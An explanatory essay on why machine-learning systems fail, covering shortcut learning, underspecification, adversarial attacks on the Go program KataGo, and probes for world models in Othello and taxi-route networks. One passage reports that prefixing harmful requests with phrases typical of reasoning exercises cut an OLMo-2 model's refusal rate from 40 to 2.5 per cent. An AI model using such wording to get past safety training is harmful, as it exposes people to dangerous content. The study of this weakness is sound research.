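# Why AI systems fail where they lack a big-picture understanding: brittleness, poor training data and the copying of human errors

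## What would it mean for an AI system to understand its task?

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples instead of having a programmer write out the rules. Machine-learning systems now translate, read medical scans, write code and prove theorems. They also fail in ways that are hard to predict, sometimes getting an easy version of a task wrong just after getting a hard one right. Many researchers explain these failures by saying that the system never understood what it was doing. They may well be right, but "understanding" is a vague word, and we can't test the claim until we decide which observations would count for or against it. A sliding-tile puzzle is a useful first example because the rules, the training data and the failure are all easy to see.

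### A strong solver that fails the easiest puzzle

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four tray with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers run in order. The science writer Aatish Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, taught it to a small GPT, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and published the results in September. (A neural network is a program made up of many simple numerical units; training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, which researchers call weights.)

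Bhatia wrote each solved puzzle as a sentence in a made-up language of 17 symbols: fifteen tiles, a blank and a full stop. The first sixteen symbols record the starting board. Each symbol after that is the tile that slides into the blank, and the full stop marks the end. A conventional program, the "teacher", solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and the network was trained only on those sentences, by guessing the next symbol. Once the board has been recorded, the next symbol is the next move, so a network that guesses well also plays well.

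On 3,000 new boards, it reproduced the teacher's exact moves 2,996 times, solved two more by a different route and failed on two. Memorisation cannot explain this score, because the puzzle has 16!/2 solvable arrangements (just over ten trillion), and a million is about 0.00001 per cent of them.

Then Bhatia gave the network a board one move away from solved. It made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It lost in the same way on a board that was already solved, where the right answer was the full stop. The network had assigned its opening mistakes a probability of more than 97 per cent.

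The cause is that random scrambling rarely produces easy boards, so they were missing from the training set. By Bhatia's figures, only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million should contain, on average, a third of one such board. Only three arrangements are solved or one move from solved, and the odds against drawing any of them as a starting board in a million draws are roughly three and a half million to one.

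This is more than a gap in the data, though, because every one of the million solutions passes through a board one move from solved just before it ends. The training data therefore included the finishing move a million times, but never with that position written out as the opening sixteen symbols and no moves before it. A player would see the same situation in both cases, because the places of the tiles and the gap, which researchers call the state, determine everything that can happen next. For the network, the two versions were very different strings of symbols, and nothing in its training forced it to treat them alike.

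Large general-purpose models had related trouble a year earlier, so the weakness was not limited to this tiny network trained only on the puzzle's notation. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the three-by-three version of the puzzle, without letting them run code or use other tools. Their failures included losing track of the board and making invalid moves. All four models now have successors, so the result is better evidence of how models performed then than of how they perform today.

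### How such systems learn

The oldest recipe is fitting labelled examples. A developer collects inputs together with the right answers, say photographs of skin lesions marked benign or malignant, and lets the network guess. An algorithm called back-propagation then works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and a training program shifts the weights accordingly. Next-token prediction is the same procedure applied to text, which supplies its own labels: the right answer is whatever came next. (A token is usually a piece of a word; in the puzzle it is a tile.) For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training pushes down the quantity

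$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come next.

Two features of this formula explain much of what happened to the puzzle network. First, training adds up the penalty over all the examples, so frequent cases contribute most of it and cases that never occur contribute nothing. What the model does in those missing cases depends on its inductive bias, the kind of rule a learning system tends to adopt when several fit the data. Second, the formula determines what the model's confidence means. The 97 per cent was an estimate of how likely a symbol was to come next in a sentence like the training sentences, not of how likely the move was to be good. The two are almost indistinguishable when the teacher is always right and the boards are well scrambled, but they differ completely near the solved board.

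The training distribution is the range of cases in a system's training data and how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the cases the system is used on. Bhatia's test shifted the distribution towards easier cases, which looks odd to people because they normally learn the easy cases first.

A language model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model. Companies then train it further. In one common method, workers compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the best, and the developer uses their choices to steer the model towards answers people prefer. Another method uses verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, and an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a program's tests, determines whether the result is correct. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the simple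 form of this method in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model takes perhaps thousands of steps to reach a solution and then receives a single grade, which is used as the training signal for every step.

In this later training, a model learns from checked results, so it is no longer confined to what people have written down and can find methods that no one showed it. But people still choose the problems. Sutskever suspected that developers unintentionally pick training problems that resemble the public tests on which they want a new model to do well, and that this explains part of the gap between test scores and usefulness.

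### Three abilities in place of one word

When researchers say that a system does not understand its task, they often mean that it has no world model. A world model is an internal representation of the states a domain can be in and how they change, which the system could use for more than one task. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out actions there before risking them. The main alternative is what researchers call a bag of heuristics, a set of separate rules of thumb that together cover most situations but don't form a consistent whole. A system with enough of these rules can seem very much like it has a world model as long as it is asked only ordinary questions.

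Brittleness is one symptom that makes people suspect the heap. A brittle system performs much worse after a change that should not matter to someone who understands the task. The cause is often a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with that answer. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review). A network that classified skin lesions with high accuracy was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler. In the training photographs, rulers often appeared beside malignant lesions but not beside benign ones.

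Finding out whether a network contains a world model requires looking inside it, which is hard. Its behaviour is easier to test. According to Mitchell, current systems are inconsistent, struggle with tasks too far from their training data, and lack a sense of when to be unsure. An outsider can measure how well a system does on each of these.

If two descriptions refer to the same situation, a system that represents that situation should give the same answer to both. The puzzle network did not, since it could finish a nearly solved board that it had reached by its own moves but failed when it started from the same board. The tester must correctly judge which cases are equivalent, which is easy for a tile puzzle but much harder for a legal question, where a change of wording may change the meaning.

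**Carrying knowledge over to new tasks.** Knowing how tiles slide should help a system reach a different target arrangement or judge whether a board is already in order. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz reminded Mitchell of a case they had discussed about five years earlier, in which a program played an Atari game superbly but had to learn it all over again if someone moved the paddle by a few pixels. Mitchell replied that the question of transfer has become harder to ask. The Atari program knew only one game, whereas a large language model has been trained on most of what people have published about mathematics or code. When it solves a new problem, an outsider can rarely tell whether it carried an idea over or had already met something close to the answer. A fair test of transfer therefore needs material that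 was certainly absent from training, which is why games with newly invented rules have become important tests.

**Noticing when a case is unfamiliar.** A careful person who meets something strange slows down or asks for help. The network's 97 per cent is a very clear failure to do this. In practical use this ability may matter most, because the people relying on a system usually don't know what its training data covered and so can't spot the unfamiliar case themselves.

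A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A pocket calculator is perfectly consistent but can't transfer anything it does to a new kind of problem. A model might apply ideas from one branch of mathematics to another and still give wrong answers with high confidence. So the question "does it understand?" will often have no single answer, but the narrower questions about each ability do, for a given model on a given date.

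### Where researchers disagree

Sutskever has made one of the strongest cases for prediction. In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, he told Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang that a network which learns to predict text accurately is "learning a world model" (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). On this view, text is a projection of the world, and the best way to predict it is to represent whatever produced it. He gave the example of a detective novel whose last page reads "that person's name is", where predicting the next word requires having solved the crime.

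The example is a good one, but it also shows a weakness in the argument. The murderer's name is one word in a very long book, and a model could predict nearly all the others well without solving the mystery. Perfect prediction might require a world model, but training delivers very good average prediction, which may not require one. The puzzle network, for example, was close to perfect on the boards it was likely to be given.

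By November 2025 Sutskever was stressing the limits of what models learn, telling Patel that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described asking a model to fix a bug, watching it introduce a second one, and getting the first bug back when he pointed out the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but does less well in later life than a classmate who practised for 100. He did not think evolution could fully explain the human advantage, since people also learn mathematics and programming robustly, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He said he had opinions about the missing principle but could not discuss them freely. The two positions are compatible, because a network can learn a good deal about the world from prediction and still hold that knowledge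 in a form that does not generalize well.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's AI chief, and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in a 2022 essay, *AI and the limits of language*, that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Their reason, as The Decoder summarised it, is that much of what people and animals know exists in neither words nor symbols. Their objection is to the training data rather than to prediction. In a conversation with James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun described the hope that a system can come to understand the structure of its data through prediction, and said that he had concentrated on video for this purpose, though it had proved much harder than text. The 15 puzzle offers little evidence for or against their argument, because the small language used for it records everything there is to know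 about the board, so the network's failure cannot come from knowledge that words leave out.

The psychologist Gary Marcus goes further in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, requiring a world model to be persistent, stable and updatable, like the table of objects and positions inside a video game. He argued in June 2025 that language models have nothing like this. His main example is chess. Language models play the opening fairly well, because thousands of recorded games begin the same way, but their play breaks down in the middle of the game and they make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3, one of the stronger models of spring 2025, to play illegally within four moves in one game and six in another. *Frontier LLMs Fail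 to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, July 2026), a post on a York University website about the chess test ChessBench, reported that leading models still sometimes made illegal moves.

This is strong evidence that the models track the board unreliably, but weaker evidence that they have no model of the board at all, since most people would also lose track of the pieces if they had only a list of moves. Marcus also claimed that language models never form proper models of anything. The success of more recent systems in unfamiliar games makes such a sweeping claim hard to defend.

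Mitchell's position is the most cautious. In The Yale Review she uses the existing term "jagged intelligence" for ability that is hard to predict, excellent on some problems and surprisingly poor on others that look similar. In people, one skill is a fair guide to related skills, which is why a school examination can stand in for a wider competence, but that inference fails for AI systems. Mitchell leaves open whether they have world models and concludes only that any they do have "are not like ours".

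The jaggedness has shifted as models have improved, but it has not gone away. In July 2026 the screenwriter John August (2026) spent several hours giving jigsaw puzzles to current models and found them "shockingly bad", when the best systems could already work alone for hours on security flaws in software. The test was informal, and August did not know why the models did so badly. The problem might be how they process images, and have little to do with how they reason about the pieces.

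### Three causes of failure

Three explanations of why a system fails underlie these disagreements. The system may lack a world model and rely on rules of thumb instead. Its training data may have been inadequate, with whole kinds of case missing, mislabelled or too rare to affect what it learned. Or it may have accurately copied the mistakes of the people it learned from, which researchers call an imitative error.

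In the puzzle experiment, the training data were inadequate and the network lacked a reliable model of the board, and each fault made the other worse. Including nearly solved boards in the training set might have hidden the lack of a world model, and a network with such a model would hardly have needed them. The network wasn't copying its teacher's mistakes, because the teacher solved every board it was given. Conversely, a chess program could track every piece flawlessly and still play badly because it learned from the games of weak players. More of those games would only make it copy the players more accurately, whereas a few thousand nearly solved boards might have been enough to fix Bhatia's network.

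## How can a system pass its tests by learning the wrong thing?

Bhatia's puzzle network failed on boards that were missing from its training set. A system can also fail on a kind of case that appeared thousands of times in its training set, because the examples could be answered correctly by an easier method than the developers intended. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It is hard to catch because the easier method usually also works in the developers' own tests.

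### How a ruler can stand in for a diagnosis

A hypothetical collection contains 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, half of them malignant. A ruler lies beside the lesion in 90 per cent of the malignant photographs and 10 per cent of the benign ones. The rule "malignant if there is a ruler" correctly classifies 4,500 of the 5,000 malignant lesions and 4,500 of the 5,000 benign ones, so it scores 90 per cent without using any information about the lesions themselves.

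Training reinforces whatever lowers the error, and relying on the ruler lowers it a great deal. A ruler is probably also easier to detect than the ragged border of a melanoma, since its straight edges and evenly spaced marks look much the same in every picture. So a network is likely to learn to rely on the ruler early, which leaves much less error to reduce by learning from the lesion itself.

The usual test will not reveal this. Before training, the developer sets aside a random tenth of the photographs, then scores the network on them afterwards. Because the split is random, rulers appear in almost the same proportions in the test photographs as in the training ones, and the ruler rule again scores about 90 per cent. Collecting a million more photographs from the same clinics would make that estimate more precise but would not reveal the problem.

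Now suppose a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler buys the system. The system labels every lesion malignant. If 50 of the clinic's next 1,000 patients have cancer, the system finds all 50 and raises 950 false alarms.

Knowing something about lesions would not necessarily prevent this. Suppose the network can also judge a lesion by its appearance, and that this judgement is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not there is a ruler. For a benign-looking lesion beside a ruler, the odds of malignancy in the training collection are

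$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}=2.25,$$

which is a probability of about 69 per cent. The ruler outweighs the lesion, so "malignant" is still the best verdict for this collection. A network that combined both clues perfectly would reach the same verdict as the ruler rule on every photograph, and would also call every lesion in the new clinic malignant. The lesion's appearance would affect only its confidence, raising it to 97 per cent when the lesion looked malignant too. In this example the lesion starts to decide the verdict only once the network can read lesions with better than 90 per cent accuracy.

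Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on new data from the same source but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. At least three features could separate the pictures: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position. The network used position, and it did no better than guessing when the objects were moved.

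Nothing in those pictures marked shape as the intended answer, so the network's inductive bias determined which feature it learned. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. But such a network might well have taken a different one.

### Ink marks and hospital tokens

The invented figures are modelled on the real skin-lesion classifier that used rulers as a shortcut, which Mitchell also discusses in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Doctors presumably use a ruler when a lesion worries them. If so, the network was relying on a sign of the doctor's opinion.

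Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that another skin classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a network needs the ink to get the best possible test score, because the doctor may have known things that the photograph does not show. Better optimisation would therefore increase the network's reliance on the ink, which won't be there in practice because the network is supposed to help the doctor decide before anyone has drawn anything.

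A similar failure occurred on a larger scale with chest X-rays. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a network detected pneumonia successfully in scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals not included in its training. It had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, using cues such as a metal token that appeared on the scan. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network could make a reasonable guess at the diagnosis by recognising the hospital. This also worked in testing because the test scans came from the same hospitals as the training scans.

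### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour and colleagues, a large team mostly from Google, found that networks with the same design, the same training data and nearly the same test score behaved differently once the data changed. They call the cause underspecification, which means that many different solutions do equally well on the training task, and chance differences between training runs determine which one the developer gets. This behavior is less predictable than a shortcut that raises the test score, which should turn up in every network trained on the same data.

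Their simplest illustration uses no neural network at all. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\left(\beta\,\frac{S}{N}-\frac{1}{D}\right)I,$$

where $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $N$ is the population, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. Early on, nearly everyone can still catch it, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the data reveal only the difference $\beta-1/D$. A transmission rate of 0.35 a day with ten infectious days gives 0.25, and so does a rate of 0.75 with two days. The two versions fit the early weeks equally well. By the standard formula for the peak, however, the first has about 36 per cent of the population infected at once and the second about 6 per cent. More decimal places in the early data would not settle which is right.

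In the main experiment, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the public photograph collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. On the ordinary test they averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on the altered photographs, so a developer who used the ordinary test to pick the best copy would have learned almost nothing about its robustness.

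Training on much more data raised average scores but did less to reduce the variation between training runs. A bigger network, first trained on 300 million images, scored 55.5 per cent on the pixelated photographs. But across 30 training runs, its scores on pictures with altered contrast varied by 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 points on the ordinary test.

The medical version of the experiment used ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, again identical except for their random initial values. The team tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. Their scores varied more than on the ordinary test, and the smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) could not easily explain all of the increase. Two of the networks gave equally trustworthy probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but differed clearly in how trustworthy their probabilities were for the fifth.

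Language models varied in the same way. The team trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate, so their scores did not reveal that some relied on gender stereotypes about twice as heavily as others. The correlation between a version's preference for "he" or "she" with a given profession and the real share of women in that profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

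The remedy depends on the cause. If the shortcut improves the test score, as the ink did, the developer has to change the data or accept a lower score. If training is underspecified, retraining with a different random seed may produce a sounder network with the same score, but the developer needs an additional test to recognise it.

### Sentence patterns and meaning

Text contains accidental features too, and some are much harder to notice than a ruler. Mitchell recounts that in 2019 researchers found that a model which seemed good at judging whether one sentence implies another was relying largely on how many words the two had in common. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues investigated whether later models had a subtler habit of associating a grammatical pattern (such as adverb, verb, name, verb) with a subject such as geography, and answering based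 on the pattern.

In a controlled experiment, the team further trained three sizes of OLMo-2, a family of openly available language models, on 21,606 examples. Each example stated a fact, such as which country a place belongs to, and each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern. The largest model completed 94 per cent of the facts correctly in the familiar wording and 93 per cent when synonyms replaced key words. It also scored 93 per cent when antonyms replaced them, although this should have changed the meaning. When the team put the same facts into the pattern used for another kind of fact, the model's accuracy dropped to 40 per cent. The smaller models' accuracy fell by similar amounts.

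With random words in the sentence, the OLMo-2 models gave the correct answer at most 28 per cent of the time. They gave the original answer far more often when the sentence's meaning was reversed. Adam Zewe of MIT News therefore overstated the result when he wrote that the models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense, such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The paper does use that example.

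The 54-point drop also has to be interpreted in light of how the patterns were written. To avoid giving away the subject, the team wrote every pattern as a vague statement that one thing is associated with another. The answer for a city might therefore be its country or its continent, and the pattern was often the best clue to which was correct. A model that used the clue was doing what its training data had made useful. The experiment shows that language models can readily learn such a link, but it gives less evidence about how often ordinary text teaches it.

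The evidence from existing training data is more realistic but messier. OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter version had trained on a set of short messages labelled by mood. When the instruction used synonyms, it classified 85 per cent of the messages correctly in some sentence patterns and 48 per cent in others. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figures were 69 and 36 per cent. But Shaib and colleagues had sorted the patterns by whether the model already answered correctly with them, so the sorting itself produced part of the gap. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because nobody outside OpenAI can confirm what it trained on. They did not test reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

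Their most worrying result concerns safety training. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 refused 40 per cent of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5 per cent when the team put a phrase typical of harmless reasoning exercises in front of them. Phrases typical of mathematics exercises had mixed effects and sometimes raised the refusal rate, so grammar alone can't explain everything. Still, whether the model refused a harmful request depended heavily on the words around it.

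### Texture and outline

A child can recognise a cat from its shadow, but image classifiers have long been better at recognising one from its fur. In 2018 *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* concluded that the networks of the day detected short pieces of edge and the relations between neighbouring pieces, but had little sensitivity to the overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues describe how a standard network classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant.

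Newer networks still recognise shapes less well than people do. *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, September 2026) describes an iScience study in which Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into solid black silhouettes, reduced others to a surface pattern, such as fur with no outline, and filled others with many small copies of the object, which preserved the details but destroyed the overall outline. None of the networks matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions, and all of them did worse than people when only the silhouette was left.

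A smaller study from the same year, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, used pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. Five leading networks chose the object matching the outline in 35 per cent of trials and the object matching the texture in 27 per cent. People who were told to name the outline got it right 87 per cent of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the networks were not given that instruction, but even if either answer counts as correct, they scored only about 61 per cent.

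More visual experience may narrow the difference. Temple University (2025) described a study in which children aged three to five recognised objects better than the best available vision models, except those with more visual experience than a person could ever have. That exception suggests that the weakness comes partly from how inefficiently the networks learn from pictures. The silhouette results suggest that more experience alone had not removed the weakness by 2026.

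Texture is a less clear-cut shortcut than a ruler, because cats have fur wherever they live. A rule based on fur will keep working in most photographs, but it is incomplete and fails when the texture is missing or misleading.

### A superhuman Go program that misjudges rings

The systems discussed so far all learned from material that people had collected. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and needed no human games as examples, which makes it harder to blame such failures on people. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure then tries possible continuations under the exact rules. During training, the network learned to match the results of the search and to predict the winner.

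Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the network about any position, but it could not see the weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained another attacker.

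The new attacker exploited a deeper fault by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,096 possibilities per move, a setting at which it plays much better than the best humans. With ten million per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the attacker itself lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which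 a professional would almost never lose.

Attempts to repair KataGo helped, but attackers could still beat it. From December 2022, its developer started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with rings. This stopped the original attacker almost completely. After the attacker was trained further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against a May 2023 network by making a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the May 2024 network. By then the developer had added more ring positions, including some from the researchers' own attackers, but another attacker still won 56 per cent of games, even though KataGo examined 65,536 possibilities per move.

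Tseng and colleagues then put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. KataGo learned to beat the earlier attackers, but the ninth won 42 per cent of games at the same high search setting. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing effort, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 possibilities per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. The training made KataGo harder to beat, particularly when it had time to search.

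They also tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network judged the safety of a group by a local method that failed for large groups. The team built a strong Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but an attacker still won 78 per cent of games against it. They suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself has little chance to discover mistakes that both sides make.

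KataGo's training data were inadequate because they contained too few instructive rings, but no human mistake was needed to cause the error. KataGo had a correct model of how the game works, since its search applied the rules exactly, but it misjudged which groups are safe. The correct model did not fix this, because the search relied on those judgments to decide which lines to follow and how to score them.

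### Does a shortcut prove that nothing was understood?

The developers of the lesion classifier observed only that a ruler made the verdict "malignant" more likely, which is compatible with a network that had also learned something about lesions. Mitchell goes further when she writes that it "learned only to associate certain image features with the 'malignant' class". This comes close to an inference critics often make too quickly, from "it used a shortcut" to "it understood nothing".

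In the invented example, the network that combined both clues could still distinguish malignant-looking lesions from the others, even though it called every lesion in the new clinic malignant. It gave the malignant-looking ones a 97 per cent probability of malignancy and the others 69 per cent. If the clinic raised the cut-off from 50 to 90 per cent, the network would classify about 80 per cent of its patients correctly. Once the ruler is discovered, the original test score is no longer evidence that the network can read lesions. To find out whether it can, someone has to test it on photographs in which the presence of a ruler is unrelated to whether the lesion is malignant.

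KataGo casts doubt on the stronger inference, that a system with such a flaw understands nothing. There is very strong evidence that it understood at least one important thing about Go badly, yet it beat every human who played it in the ordinary way. If KataGo "understands nothing" about Go, the same is true of every Go professional, and the phrase no longer separates players who understand the game from those who don't.

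Defenders of AI systems also reply that people and animals take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were actually navigating by the smell of the paint. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a student who memorises a chapter and outscores a classmate who cares about the subject, because the multiple-choice exam rewards memorisation.

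Animals take shortcuts too. Researchers concluded only that the rats had not shown colour vision, not that they knew nothing about mazes, and we should draw an equally narrow conclusion about a network that takes a shortcut. But the comparison with animals and people is much less reassuring about reliability. People also recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, but Geirhos and colleagues note that removing those surroundings harms people's answers much less than a network's. People can also often drop a bad rule once someone points it out. Novices can learn to defend against the ring attack from a simple explanation, whereas KataGo still lost to new versions of it after seventeen months of training that included rings.

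That comparison is a little unfair, because the attackers could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they liked. No human expert has ever faced an opponent with that advantage.

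## Do trained networks contain a model of the world?

KataGo's programmers gave it the rules of Go, but a language model has to learn from sequences of symbols. If it has a model of a game or a city, it must have formed that model while learning to predict the sequences. Researchers have looked for these internal models mostly in small artificial worlds, where they know every possible state and can check a network's answers exactly.

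### A board that nobody showed the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so working out the current board from a list of moves takes some effort.

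Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a string of at most 60 symbols, one for each square where a player had put a disc. The team didn't tell the network that there was a board, that square C4 is next to B4, or that discs change colour. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the team trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

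The team then tested whether the network represented the board internally. They trained probes, small models that read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity, to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted numbers, got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong at every layer. A slightly more complicated probe got the error down to 1.7 per cent. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 25 per cent of the time, so most of the information it read had come from training.

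The linear probe had failed because it was trained to identify each disc's colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works very well if it is trained to identify whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it doesn't, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc is black exactly when $s \times t = +1$. A linear probe can't multiply, so it can't recover the colour even if the network represents both $s$ and $t$ perfectly. The network doesn't particularly need the colour either, because which moves are legal depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move.

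This difference matters more in light of *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), which re-examined the probes by comparing them with a crude baseline that uses the placement of the discs but ignores later changes of colour. The linear black-or-white probe, with 75 per cent accuracy, did worse than the baseline. A more complicated black-or-white probe reached 89 per cent, but this closed only 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The linear "mine or theirs" probe was right 99 per cent of the time and closed 92 per cent of the gap. The evidence that the network contains a model of the board therefore holds up well, but mainly for a board described from the point of view of the player about to move.

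### Holding information and using it

A probe can be misleading because it may calculate something the network has not. The list of moves determines the board position, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from a network that merely stored the list, even if the network never used the position itself. In the same way, someone can keep every receipt without ever adding up the year's spending.

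To test whether the network used this internal board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the network's internal activity partway through its calculation, until the probe showed that a chosen square had changed, and then let the calculation continue. A network that used the board should then predict the moves that would be legal on the altered one. The team counted each legal move the network missed and each illegal move it included as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the adjustment to 0.12 with it.

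In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more impressive because those boards could not have appeared in training. It is strong evidence that the network uses its internal board to predict legal moves. But a world model should also be useful for other tasks, and this experiment tested only the one the network was trained on.

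### A bag of rules

A programmer would keep track of an Othello board by starting with the four central discs and updating the board after every move. The network can't easily do this because it has only eight layers, which give it eight successive steps of calculation for a game that may already be 40 moves long.

Researchers who later examined the network's individual neurons found a more piecemeal system. One neuron becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then makes the internal board more likely to show B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule applies only to that part of the board, and later layers have to correct it when it is wrong, as it sometimes is. Hundreds of other neurons each detect a few arrangements that make one particular move legal. The researchers' best guess was that the network relies on a large collection of simple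 rules, but they couldn't rule out a more compact procedure working alongside them.

Quanta Magazine compares the search for a world model to the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man touches one part of the animal and mistakes it for a snake, a tree or a rope. Researchers hope to find a complete model inside a network, but instead they find separate heuristics, or rules of thumb. The magazine adds that large language models can hold an enormous number of these heuristics, which can work well together.

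The two descriptions are compatible, since the heuristics in the Othello network together produce an accurate representation of the board, which the network uses. The difference should matter in practice in unusual situations, for which training may not have produced enough heuristics.

### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a trained network contains a model of the streets of Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a sentence with a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. A network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes then gave directions between pairs of places that were not in its training data. Nearly all its routes could be driven,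 and 97 per cent were the shortest available. A linear probe correctly identified the current intersection from the network's activity 91 per cent of the time.

The usual standards, by which this network had learned the map, can be far too easy to meet. The researchers show this with a modified version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. Columns are almost never full, so a program that picks one of the seven at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. It gets a nearly perfect score without representing anything about the board.

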